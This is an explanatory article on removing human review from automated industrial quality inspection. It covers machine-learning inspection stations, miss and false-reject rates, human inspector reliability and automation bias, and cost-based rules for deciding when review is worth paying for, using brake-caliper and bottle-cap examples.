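# When automated quality inspection can run without human review

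## What does it mean to remove human review from inspection?

Quality inspection determines whether a part moves to the next manufacturing step or leaves the line because it fails its specification. For most of industrial history, people made that decision by eye and with gauges. Factories began using cameras and measuring software alongside inspectors decades ago, and they are now adding machine learning models, which engineers train on example images instead of programming rule by rule. Similar models analyze X-ray images and ultrasound signals in non-destructive testing (NDT), which looks for flaws without damaging the part.

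An automated inspection system may only mark suspicious spots for an inspector to judge, or it may make the decision itself. In industrial X-ray inspection, these are called assisted and automatic defect recognition, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Automatic defect recognition*. Here, human review means that a person examines the part or its image and can overturn the machine's decision before the part moves on. A supervisor who watches reject statistics is not doing human review, because they examine no parts. Neither is an inspector who finds a bad part in the warehouse a day later, because the part has already moved on.

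### From the camera to the reject gate

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch in India runs in series production. It inspects fuel injector needles, which are small polished steel parts with a sealing end (the seat) and a shaft. A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the machinery, turns each needle in steps of 20 degrees and triggers two cameras at each step, producing 18 pictures of the seat and 18 of the shaft. One model outlines possible defects on the seat and gives each a confidence score, and the station discards detections that score below 0.50. A second model classifies each shaft picture as good or bad.

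Ten written rules then decide whether the needle passes. The engineers took them from Bosch's existing quality standards and converted the measurements from millimetres into pixels. On most of the lower seat, a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels is tolerable, and a grinding mark may reach 40 by 30. No picture may have more than five tolerable marks. The shaft fails if at least three of its 18 pictures are bad. The rules produce a result of OK or not OK, and on a typical line the controller then opens a gate or fires an air jet to remove a rejected part.

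Other stations work without a catalogue of defects. In *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on images of good plastic vials, which come off a pharmaceutical line in strips of five. The model compresses each image and redraws it. It redraws normal vials well but unfamiliar burns or specks badly, so the mismatch between the image and its copy serves as an anomaly score. The software cuts three pictures of a strip into 60 patches, compares each patch's score with a threshold for that region of the vial, and rejects the whole strip if any patch exceeds its threshold. This must finish within the 500 milliseconds before the next strip's pictures arrive, so nobody has time to check the decision at the station.

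The model gives each vial an anomaly score, but engineers choose the threshold above which a vial is rejected. Lowering the threshold lets fewer bad vials through but wastes more good ones, and raising it does the reverse. A single setting can avoid both errors only if the scores of good and bad parts do not overlap at all. Like a lower threshold, the one-bad-patch rule reduces missed defects but increases false rejects, and Ferrari and colleagues had to retune their thresholds to keep false rejects within the project's limits. On a test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, both error rates ended up at roughly 3 to 4 percent.

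### Two errors, three rates

Counting errors requires a ground truth, the best available determination of whether a part is really defective. For the Bosch needles, it came from the factory's established quality assessment, which ran independently of the new system. Four outcomes are then possible. The numbers in brackets are the counts Krishnaraj and Chopade report for 380 needles.

| | Part is really defective | Part is really good |
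|---|---|---|
| Machine rejects | Correct reject (104) | False reject (30) |
| Machine accepts | Escape (0) | Correct accept (246) |

An escape is a defective part that inspection accepts. A false reject, also called a "false call" in electronics and nondestructive testing, is a good part that inspection rejects. The miss rate is the share of defective parts that inspection accepts, here 0 of 104. The false reject rate is the share of good parts that it rejects, here 30 of 276, or 10.9%. The escape rate, which customers care about, is the share of accepted parts that are defective, usually given in parts per million (ppm). Confusing the escape rate with the miss rate, which has a different denominator, can make an estimate wrong by a factor of hundreds.

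A decision about human review has to rest on the error rate of the whole station, and the model's error rate is a poor guide to that. On single pictures, the Bosch seat model found only 37% of the defects that people had marked. The station still caught every defective needle in the test, because a scratch hidden by a reflection at one angle may show clearly at the next, and one rejectable defect is enough to reject a needle. False rejects also differed widely between the model and the station. Without the written rules, the same models with the same settings would have rejected 159 of the 276 good needles, or 57.6%.

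Even a station's miss rate is an average across types of defect. The seat model learned from a dataset with 1,099 images of delamination but only 27 of faulty grinding at the neck, and Krishnaraj and Chopade suspect that the categories with few images contributed to its misses. If the mix of defects on the line changes, the station's miss rate changes too, even if the model stays the same.

### Why it matters that defects are rare

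Production lines make mostly good parts, so the most familiar measure of performance, accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), can be misleading. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) uses data from a circuit-board line on which about 99% of the soldering spots that an older inspection machine had rejected were in fact good. As a baseline, the paper includes a dummy model that calls every spot good. This model found no defects, yet it reached 99.2% accuracy, more than all but one of the trained models in the comparison.

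Two hypothetical factories, with illustrative figures that later sections reuse, show how the rarity of defects affects the other figures. One makes 100,000 bottle caps a day, of which 0.5% are defective. The other makes 2,000 brake calipers a day, of which 0.1% are defective. A caliper is the clamp that presses the brake pads against the disc. It is safety-critical, meaning its failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Both factories use an inspection system with a miss rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 0.5%. Fifty days of caliper production equals one day of cap production, so counts over those periods can be compared directly.

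| | Bottle caps, 1 day | Brake calipers, 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Parts made | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Defective parts | 500 | 100 |
| Correct rejects | 495 | 99 |
| Escapes | 5 | 1 |
| False rejects | about 500 | about 500 |
| Escape rate | about 50 ppm | about 10 ppm |
| Rejects that are really defective | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 6 |

The same machine gives an escape rate five times lower on the calipers, and the whole of that difference comes from the process upstream. In symbols, let $p$ be the share of parts that are defective, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false reject rate. Then

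$$\text{escape rate} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)} \approx pm$$

where the approximation holds as long as $p$ and $f$ are small. For the calipers, $0.001 \times 0.01$ gives 10 ppm. The formula has an unwelcome side. If a worn tool raises the share of defective calipers tenfold, the escape rate rises tenfold too, with an inspection system that performs exactly as well as it did in its tests.

The share of rejects that are really defective follows from the same three numbers:

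$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

As the defect rate $p$ shrinks, false rejects come to outnumber correct ones. On an average day the caliper system rejects two defective parts and ten good ones. Test sets tend to hide this effect because engineers include many defects so that there is something to detect. More than a quarter of Bosch's 380 needles were defective, so most of the rejects in that test were correct. On a line where one needle in a thousand is defective, the same 10.9% false reject rate would produce around 109 false rejects for every correct one.

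### Where a person can stand

A factory that wants human review has to decide which parts a person looks at. The five options require very different amounts of labour.

| The person checks | Caps per day | Calipers per day | Role in ENIQ's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Only rejects | about 1,000 | about 12 | 3 |
| Only undecided parts | depends on the limits | depends on the limits | between 3 and 4 |
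| Only an audit sample | as many as the factory picks | as many as the factory picks | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Full human review is realistic for the calipers but hardly for the caps. One person could check a day's calipers in five and a half hours at ten seconds each. Checking a day's caps would take nearly 28 hours without a break, even at one second each.

Circuit-board assembly lines ordinarily review only rejects. As Pfab and Rothering describe it, boards that the optical inspection machine accepts go straight to the next process step, while boards that it rejects go to a manual station, where an operator releases the false calls. People commonly say that such a line has human review, which is true in a sense, but the operator never handles accepted boards and so cannot catch any escapes. The operator can also add escapes by releasing defective boards. Suppose an inspector in the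 caliper factory reviews every reject and wrongly releases one in a hundred of the defective ones. Over 50 days, this review would save about 500 good calipers from scrap but raise the number of escapes from one to about two.

A system can also have a third output, undecided, for parts on which its confidence is low. The decision engine in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), for instance, sends a surface image to a person if the top score is under 0.90. Whether a person sees a doubtful part can also depend on the stage at which the doubt arises. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage design for inspecting the printed casings of Philips shavers. An anomaly detector accepts every unit that scores below a threshold and flags the rest for a second model, which names the defect and passes uncertain cases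 to a person. The reviewer therefore never sees a unit that the detector accepted, even if its score was close to the threshold. The team has not yet tested the complete pipeline on a production line.

In an audit, a person checks a sample of the machine's decisions after it has made them, usually when the part has already moved on. Audits let a factory estimate the error rate, but a factory that keeps only audits has removed human review in the sense defined above.

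The fullest official account of these positions comes from the nuclear industry. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), or Recommended Practice 13, is guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) on inspecting nuclear plant components in service. Its principles can also apply to manufacturing. The guidance remains current, since ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) added it to an appendix. It distinguishes four roles for a machine-learning model.

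1. A person analyses all the data, and the model screens the same data independently as a second opinion.
2. A person analyses all the data, with the model raising an alert wherever it detects a flaw-like pattern.
3. The model takes over part of the analysis, typically so that the person looks only at the areas it has flagged.
4. The model does the whole analysis: it detects flaws, locates them, determines their type and measures their size.

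ENIQ concludes that all four roles call for qualification, the formal demonstration before use that an inspection system meets its required performance. This includes role 1, the second opinion, even though a person still does the full job. Analysts who know the model's results may rely on them, which turns role 1 into role 2 without anyone deciding to make that change.

For escapes, the important change is between roles 2 and 3. Up to role 2, a person looks at everything, but from role 3 on, nobody looks at the areas the model leaves unflagged, even if the plant employs as many inspectors as before. ENIQ states that the model takes over responsibility for those areas. In practice, this means that qualification has to prove that the model detects flaws, because no later step will catch the ones it misses.

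### Removal in steps

Researchers in non-destructive testing (NDT) divide the move from manual to automated inspection into levels. *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford, 2021) sets out a scale from level 0, where a trained operator does everything by hand, to level 4, where the system even designs the inspection. At level 2, the system may accept parts by itself if it is highly confident. The paper notes that some mass producers had long since fully automated simple inspections of parts with precisely known geometry, so the levels describe difficult inspections better than simple ones.

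*Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic et al., 2025) applies the scale to the reading of ultrasound data from aircraft composites. At level 1 the software highlights areas and the operator makes every decision. At level 2 one option is to run two models on different views of the same data and have a person decide only where they disagree. At level 3 a third model, slower and more precise, settles those disagreements, while the operator only supervises and can override it. At level 4 a single model makes the decisions. Tunukovic et al. rate the risk as low at level 1 and very high at level 4. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they reflect a serious concern that models often fail on data unlike their training data, where an inspector can fall back on an understanding of how the technique works.

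A period of parallel running separates each step from the next. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, recommends that a factory first test a model on real production images it has never processed, then run it in a controlled or shadow phase before it makes any autonomous decisions. In a shadow phase, the software gives verdicts, but the old inspection process still determines what happens to the parts. Klein wants this phase to cover different batches, lighting conditions, line speeds and camera settings. He works for Zetamotion, an inspection software vendor, and favours having people handle exceptions even after this phase, at least for complex products with subtle defects.

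In circuit board inspection, people first stopped reviewing the boards that the machine accepted, which include any defects it missed. They kept reviewing the rejects, where most of the work is rescuing good boards, and engineers are now trying to automate that work too. Pfab and Rothering studied a model that sits between the inspection machine and the manual station and releases boards it classifies as false calls, meaning good boards that the machine rejected. They set it two targets: to clear at least 40% of the false calls, and to let through no more than 1% of the real defects that the machine had caught. The model saves labour because operators no longer judge the boards it releases, but their verdicts were also the ground truth for checking the model. The factory therefore stops producing that record when it starts to depend on the model being right. Pfab and Rothering suggest that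 people keep checking a random sample.

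## How much protection does a human reviewer add?

The people whose verdicts serve as ground truth also make mistakes. Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones (*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 2015).

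The plan in See (2014), *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, called for inspectors with at least a year of regular inspection work, who would train to 90% accuracy before the test began. Inspectors spent about a minute checking each small foil tab for tears, creases or misplaced foil. In the early data, their accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect.

At a minute each, inspecting the caliper factory's 2,000 calipers a day this way would take more than 33 hours. With a false reject rate of 35%, the inspection would also reject about 700 good calipers a day.

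Human error rates depend heavily on the task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See et al., 2017) puts the lowest rate at about 1 in 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. It cites detection rates of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible.

Colin Drury, who has studied inspection since the 1970s, divides the work into searching for a suspicious spot and deciding whether it is bad enough to reject. His model of these two steps fitted inspectors' hits and false alarms well, with correlations above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets. People are worse at searching than at deciding, but training helps. *Better Than Hit or Miss* (Peters, Stone and colleagues) reports that inspectors of metal castings covered more of the surface after learning to scan it in rows, though they still had trouble telling acceptable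 surfaces from unacceptable ones. A person who reviews only the machine's rejects has little searching to do, but one who reviews accepted parts has to search each part in full.

### Where the usual figures come from

Quality managers often repeat that inspectors have error rates of 20 to 30%, or that inspecting every part is 80% effective. See and colleagues attribute the first figure to a 1975 book by Drury and Fox, and See's own review of research since the 1950s also describes such rates as common.

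The 80% figure has no confirmed source, although it is close to what See measured. People usually attribute it to Joseph Juran, a founder of modern quality management. In *100% Inspection*, a thread on a forum for quality professionals, RCW asked where Juran had written it. Nobody who replied gave a page or named a study, though one member mentioned an original study of complex circuit boards. *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on the blog A Lean Journey, gives Juran's figure as 87%.

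An inspector's accuracy rate is easy to misread. In a vendor's blog post, *10 defects AI catches that humans miss*, Kuusisto (2026) reasons that at 80% accuracy a line running 10,000 parts a shift ships 2,000 mistakes. If 0.5% of the parts are defective and inspectors misjudge 20% of good and defective parts alike, they do make 2,000 wrong decisions, but 1,990 of those are good parts rejected and only 10 are defective parts shipped.

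A member of the forum thread made another mistake by multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 and concluding that a second inspector lowers effectiveness to 64%. The member should have multiplied the miss rates. If each inspector misses 20% of defects independently of the other, both miss only 4%, and together they catch 96%. Whether people's errors are independent is a separate question. In a test of a more limited double check, See had a second inspector re-examine only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. In the final analysis, See found the method neither effective nor efficient at improving overall accuracy, although the early data had looked promising.

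### What changes when the machine goes first

Suppose a person looks at every part the machine has accepted. Let $h$ be that person's miss rate on the defective parts among them. With $N$ parts, a defective share $p$ and a machine miss rate $m$, the number of escapes is

$$N \, p \, m \, h$$

It is tempting to fill in $h$ with the person's ordinary miss rate. But the defects that remain may be unusually hard to see, for instance because poor lighting hides them in an image that the machine and the person both rely on. (Two machines can share errors in the same way.)

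The remaining defects are also very rare. Without a machine, an inspector in the caliper factory would encounter two defective calipers a day, while a reviewer checking the calipers the machine had accepted would encounter one in 50 days, among more than 99,000 good ones. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active search into passive supervision, which makes lapses of attention worse. They cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, and consider human detection ineffective in production systems with about one defect per million parts. The accepted calipers, with 10 defects per million, are not far from that rate.

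Knowing that a machine has already checked a part can also affect how a reviewer inspects it. The reviewer may accept the machine's answer too readily, which is called automation bias, or put in less effort than they would alone, which is called social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment designed to look for social loafing in work with a robot. In it, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board a student uncovered and how long it took.

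One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The robot only moved as if it were inspecting, and the researchers had added the marks. For the first three-quarters of the session, every defect had a mark. In the last quarter, 5 of the 24 defects had none.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects and missed 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. These are exactly the defects a reviewer is needed to catch. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the image area, took about equally long and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

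The result is based on five defects and a small group of students, and the test statistic (Z = −1.83) passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The experiment also cannot separate social loafing from automation bias, because the robot was both a teammate and a machine that had been right for most of the session. The review still helped. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 defects, and a person working alone would also find about 19, at the 80% detection rate of the students who had no robot. The robot and a student together would find about 22, provided the student left the correct marks in place.

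Checkers can also become more careful. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) asked 55 people, most of them NDT trainees, to check another inspector's report on ultrasound images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. She had planted 13 errors in the report: three missing flaws, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Telling one group that the inspector had long experience, and the other group nothing about him, made no measurable difference. On average, participants had fewer misses and false alarms than the report but just as many sizing errors, and most rated their own work above the supposed inspector's. Bertović thinks they saw how poor the report was and compensated for it. In a companion experiment, 29 people did equally well whether they thought they were working alone or expected someone to repeat the task after them.

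The two studies' results are compatible if reviewers adjust to the errors they encounter. They would stay alert when the machine is often wrong but have little reason to doubt it when it is nearly always right. In that case, $h$ rises as $m$ falls, so improving the machine makes its reviewer less effective. This is an inference, because neither experiment varied the machine's error rate. But Bertović cites a consistent result from a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, in which people checking transcripts made more errors when they believed they were working with a reliable system.

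Bertović also tested an automated aid for evaluating nondestructive testing (NDT) data. Participants accepted some of the aid's errors and rejected some of its correct answers, which made their flaw size measurements less reliable than the aid's own.

The next table applies these miss rates to the calipers. The rates come from other tasks, so the table only shows how strongly the results depend on $h$.

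| Reviewer's miss rate on defects the machine accepted | Basis | One escape in |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | | 50 production days |
| 15% | See's inspectors; students working alone | about 330 days |
| 34% | Students working after the robot | about 150 days |
| 90% | Hardest type of defect in See's early data | about 56 days |

### How safety engineering credits a human check

In layer-of-protection analysis, which the process industries use to estimate risk, engineers multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails. They count a safeguard only if it works independently of the others. By convention, they usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm has a failure probability of at least 0.1, and so reduces risk at most tenfold. Even that requires a clear alarm, enough time to act and a procedure the operator has practised.

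Most of the inspection figures above would not justify a tenfold credit. Review with a 15% miss rate reduces escapes by a factor of 6.7, compared with 3 to 5 for a miss rate of 20 to 30% and 2.9 for 34%. The convention also depends on an alarm to signal when the operator should act, whereas a person reviewing accepted parts gets no signal that one of them is bad.

Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants gives formulas for how often a checker fails when their judgment depends on the first person's work. If the checker would fail with probability $N$ when working independently, the probability rises to $(1+6N)/7$ with moderate dependence and $(1+N)/2$ with high dependence. With $N = 0.15$, the results are 27% and 58%. The 34% for students who followed the robot lies between them.

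### Novel defects, context and stopping the line

Many engineers value human reviewers most for abilities that miss rates on known defects don't measure. A reviewer may notice a kind of damage that is missing from the training data, may recognize that a mark is harmless because of its location, and can stop the line when the same odd scratch appears on three parts in a row.

Some evidence supports combining people and machines. In a 1983 study described by See and colleagues, Drury and Sinclair tested an automated system on jet engine roller bearings and found that neither unaided people nor full automation did the job well. Ten years later, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one of them. Both studies are too old to settle how today's models compare with people.

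Evidence on novel defects is much weaker. Cymek and colleagues gave their students a printout of the three defect types, and See's inspectors had a list of eight, so neither experiment could show whether people notice new types. Kuusisto's statement that people are "excellent at novel, context-heavy calls" is a notable concession from someone whose company sells AI inspection, but it is still an opinion.

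A factory can sometimes tell when to stop the line without having someone look at every part. With statistical process control, it tracks measurements from the process itself and can tell that defects have become more likely before it finds any. A person may still spot a new kind of problem that no sensor measures, which is a plausible reason to keep a reviewer. A factory can test whether its own reviewers catch such problems.

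### Measuring a plant's own reviewers

A reviewer can overturn the machine correctly or wrongly, in either direction. For a caliper reviewer who sees every part and can change any decision, the cases over 50 days look like this:

| Machine's decision | Calipers | If the reviewer overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a defective caliper | 1 | Prevents an escape |
| Accepts a good caliper | about 99,400 | Wastes a good part |
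| Rejects a good caliper | about 500 | Saves a good part |
| Rejects a defective caliper | 99 | Creates an escape |

The plant needs a separate rate for each row. The total number of overturned decisions is a poor measure of the protection a reviewer adds, because when a reviewer releases 500 rejected calipers, all 500 may be good, or ten may be defective.

A reviewer who also checks accepted parts can still create more escapes than they prevent. Let $r$ be the share of correctly rejected parts that the reviewer wrongly releases. Review lowers the number of escapes only if

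$$(1-m)\,r < m\,(1-h)$$

With a machine miss rate of 1% and $h$ at 34%, $r$ must stay below about 1 in 150 for review to reduce escapes. A reviewer who wrongly releases 1 in 100 would raise the expected number of escapes from 1 to about 1.3, despite catching most of what the machine missed. For safety-critical parts, a plant can avoid this by letting reviewers reject parts that the machine accepted but not release parts that it rejected.

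One case in 50 days is far too few to estimate the first row's rate from normal production. The plant has to add challenge parts, which have known defects, to the reviewer's ordinary work without announcing them. The test should include defects that the machine accepts, defects of a kind the reviewers have never seen, and good parts that the machine wrongly rejects. Someone independent of both the machine and the reviewer must verify each part's true condition, and each part needs a tracked serial number so that none reaches a customer. If challenge parts come too often, defects stop being rare and the reviewers will probably look better than they are.

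To measure automation bias, the plant can hide the machine's result from reviewers for a random share of parts and compare their miss rates with and without it. If reviewers miss far fewer defects without the result, they should record their own judgement before seeing it.

Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for such a test. Bertovic, Given and colleagues (2022), in *Human Factors in der POD*, note that probability of detection, the usual measure of reliability in NDT, covers only a system's technical ability to find a flaw. ENIQ adds that even highly experienced, qualified inspectors vary, and that differences between a qualification trial and a real inspection can affect how good they appear. A plant also can't easily select good reviewers in advance. In studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, reported by See and colleagues, no test or group of tests explained more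 than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

The plant should therefore keep results for each reviewer, type of defect and time in the shift, and repeat the test. See's literature review found no defect that every inspector detects, and found that how well the same inspectors detect defects changes over time. The false reject rate can also drift. PharmTech (2010) describes a manufacturer whose visual inspectors typically rejected 2 to 5% of finished vials for spots on the stoppers, until the rate rose above 20% within weeks. PharmTech recommends comparing results against a fixed standard. The plant's records of reviewer results also provide a baseline if a model has to match the process it replaces.

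Reviewers should see their own results. Bertović describes a 2013 experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel in which people watched an automated system less closely when they believed a partner was watching it too. The effect shrank when they expected the researchers to record their individual performance and report it to them.

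## How does the cost of a wrong decision set the need for review?

Suppose a plant has tested its reviewers with challenge parts and found that they catch 70% of the defects the machine accepts. Whether the review is worth paying for depends on how much those defects would have cost if nobody had caught them.

Let $q$ be the machine's escape rate, $L$ the average loss from one escape and $c$ the cost of reviewing one accepted part. As before, $h$ is the reviewer's miss rate, so the reviewer catches a share $1-h$ of the escapes. Each review costs $c$ for certain. It saves $L$ only if the part is defective and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability $q(1-h)$. Review of accepted parts therefore pays when

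$$q\,(1-h)\,L > c$$

Review is worthwhile only when an escape costs more than the break-even loss, $c/(q(1-h))$. The review costs below are illustrative. At a labour rate of $36 an hour, they cover five seconds of review per cap and 200 seconds per caliper.

| | Bottle caps | Brake calipers |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | 50 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Share of escapes the reviewer catches | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of one review | $0.05 | $2 |
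| Cost of reviewing 100,000 accepted parts | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Escapes this prevents | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Break-even loss per escape | about $1,430 | about $286,000 |

A leaking cap on a bottle of lemonade costs a refund and perhaps a customer, far less than $1,430. The same leak on a bottle of drain cleaner might cost more than that. For the caliper, a single lawsuit could exceed $286,000, but $L$ is an average over everything that counts as a defect, and most escapes may never hurt anyone. If only one escaped caliper in 20 has a flaw that affects braking, and the others cost almost nothing, that one must cost about $5.7 million for review to be worth its cost. A plant does better to run the calculation separately for each type of defect, since $q$, $h$ and $L$ all differ between a crack and a paint blemish.

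The break-even loss also depends on the reviewer's catch rate. At 10%, the rate for the hardest defects in See's early data, the caliper's break-even loss rises to $2 million. A second reviewer is harder to justify than the first, because fewer escapes remain to be caught. Even if the second reviewer is as good as the first, the break-even loss for the second check is about $950,000. In practice it would be higher, since *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each stage of reinspection.

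### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule for parts arriving from a supplier. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that the plant compares the share of defective parts with $k_1/k_2$, where $k_1$ is the cost of inspecting one part and $k_2$ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. The plant should inspect none of the parts if the share is below this ratio and all of them if it is above. In automated inspection, the machine corresponds to the supplier and the human reviewer to the plant's inspector. If the reviewer misses nothing, the two rules are identical, with $c$ in place of $k_1$, $L$ in place of $k_2$ and $q$ in place of the supplier's defect rate.

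One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television.

The rule never recommends inspecting half the parts because, when nobody can tell the parts apart beforehand, each review has the same expected benefit. If the first review is worth doing, so is the last. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) gives figures for a plant that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with a record of three defective parts per million. Without inspection, the plant can expect a lot containing a defective part about every 249 days. Inspecting 510 of the 1,000 parts lengthens the interval to 499 days, so inspecting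 about half the parts removes about half the risk. Reviews no longer have the same expected benefit when a machine gives each part a confidence score, because the plant can then send people the parts most likely to be bad.

Deming's $k_2$ is a repair cost because the rule assumes that the plant tests the finished product and that any defective part makes it fail. Such a test can greatly lower $L$. Suppose a caliper defect that reaches the road costs $1 million on average, but a test of the assembled brake catches 95% of these defects, at a cost of $200 each. The average loss per escape falls to about $50,000, and reviewing every caliper is no longer worth the cost. The test lowers $L$ only for defects it can detect. A pressure test finds a casting that leaks today, but it may pass one with a crack that will open after two years of braking.

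For defects that no later test catches, Baudin accepts Deming's logic but doubts that anyone can supply the numbers it needs, because he thinks most of the cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to price. Deming had already gone further in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), arguing that no dollar value can capture a customer's unhappiness or the business lost through it. He thought cost-benefit analysis was useful but seriously limited, and guessed that Japanese manufacturers would have voted against statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on it.

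### Reviewing accepts and reviewing rejects

The calculation so far covers accepted parts. Rejected parts need a different one because the machine's two errors have different consequences. A false reject wastes a good product, as Sapoutzoglou and colleagues put it, while a false accept may let a defect continue through production. Reviewing rejected parts saves good ones, but it cannot catch defects the machine has accepted, and a reviewer may pass a defective part that the machine had correctly rejected.

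If a reviewer in the caliper factory wrongly releases one in a hundred of the defective rejects, reviewing all 600 rejects from 50 days saves about 500 good calipers and adds about one escape. The review costs $1,200 and, at $60 per good caliper, saves $30,000, so it pays only if an escape costs less than about $29,000. Reviewing accepted calipers pays only if an escape costs more than $286,000, so with these figures no escape cost justifies both kinds of review. Above $286,000, the plant should review the accepted calipers and scrap the rejects without review.

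Circuit-board lines do the opposite, which can make sense when a good board is worth a lot and a bad one is likely to fail a later test. Neither kind of review makes sense for the caps. The day's 500 wrongly rejected caps are worth perhaps $10 at two cents each, and finding them among the 1,000 rejects would cost $50.

The same asymmetry affects where the machine's threshold belongs. Suppose the machine could state the true probability that a part is defective. If both errors cost the same, it should reject any part that is more likely bad than good. With a good part worth $V$, it should instead reject when the probability exceeds

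$$\frac{V}{V+L}$$

If rejecting a good caliper wastes $60 and accepting a defective one loses $286,000, the two decisions have the same expected cost when the probability of a defect is about 1 in 4,800. A perfect reviewer would add the most value near that probability, among parts that a machine would ordinarily call good with great confidence. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that when all errors count equally, a perfect reviewer is most valuable for cases equally likely to belong to either class, but they leave unequal costs for later work.

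### Pressure to loosen the threshold

Reviewing rejects can also affect safety. If the caliper plant stops reviewing them, it scraps about ten good calipers a day, and a manager sees that $600 in every daily report. The cost of an escape may appear a year later, on someone else's budget, or never. Loosening the threshold lets more defective calipers through, but it is the obvious way to reduce the scrap, and Ferrari and colleagues retuned their thresholds for this reason. According to Quality Digest, when measurement error could let bad products ship, manufacturers can tighten inspection, but the cost in rejected good ones is often prohibitive.

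Suppose a looser setting halves the caliper plant's false rejects and doubles its miss rate from 1% to 2%. Over 50 days it saves 250 good calipers, worth $15,000, and adds one escape. Reviewing the rejects also added about one escape, but it saved nearly twice as much money. On these invented figures, review is the better way to recover yield. The objection is therefore a good one wherever scrap is expensive. A plant can still stop reviewing rejects, but it should first settle the threshold and accept the scrap cost. It should then treat any later loosening as a change to the inspection system that needs new test evidence.

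Counting the defects found will not show that a machine is passing defective items, because a less strict machine finds fewer defects. Deming describes a company that lowered its defect count by getting rid of eight of its ten inspectors, which looks like a success "until the defectives start coming back with claims attached."

### Where the money rule breaks down

Injuries are the most obvious difficulty. A plant can put a price on them, much as regulators do when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. If the caliper plant counts a death as a $10 million loss and ignores all other costs, review is worth its cost when more than about 1 in 35 escaped calipers kills someone. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the plant would save $1 million a year by not reviewing (at 250 working days), and its customers would suffer one additional death roughly every 29 years.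 Many people would find that trade unacceptable, partly because the plant keeps the savings while drivers bear the risk. The problem is worse if the plant relies on its own accounts, which include an injury only to the extent that someone sues, a regulator fines the company or customers leave.

Deming points out that a defective item will inevitably get out now and then, however careful the manufacturer is. Even a plant that refuses to price injuries and reviews every caliper therefore has to decide whether to pay for a second reviewer, and then a third. But putting a price on injuries doesn't give drivers a reason to accept the risk, and it is reasonable to ask for such a reason before removing a check that works. Deming listed safety-critical parts as a separate reason to inspect, alongside the cost calculation.

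Rare catastrophes can make the average loss per escape, $L$, an unreliable guide to whether review is needed, even if money is all that matters. Suppose one escaped caliper in 1,000 leads to a recall and lawsuits costing $300 million. This adds $300,000 to $L$, which is enough by itself to justify the cost of review. But the plant has only about five escapes a year, so such an event would happen about once every 200 years on average. An estimate of $L$ based on the plant's records would almost certainly be much too low, and nobody could tell from those records that it was wrong. Even an accurate average wouldn't account for the additional harm of a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

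Faults that repeat across a batch affect the other side of the formula, the escape rate. Suppose that once in 500 working days a damaged mould spoils 500 calipers in a row, in a way that the machine can't detect. Over the million calipers made in that time, this raises the average escape rate from 10 ppm to 510 ppm. The break-even loss drops from $286,000 to about $5,600, so under the formula it is now worth reviewing every caliper. But checking every fiftieth caliper would take far less work, and the inspector would see ten of the bad ones and very probably notice at least one. If people couldn't see the damage either, full review would fail too. The all-or-none result no longer holds, because finding one bad part is now evidence that the next may be bad.

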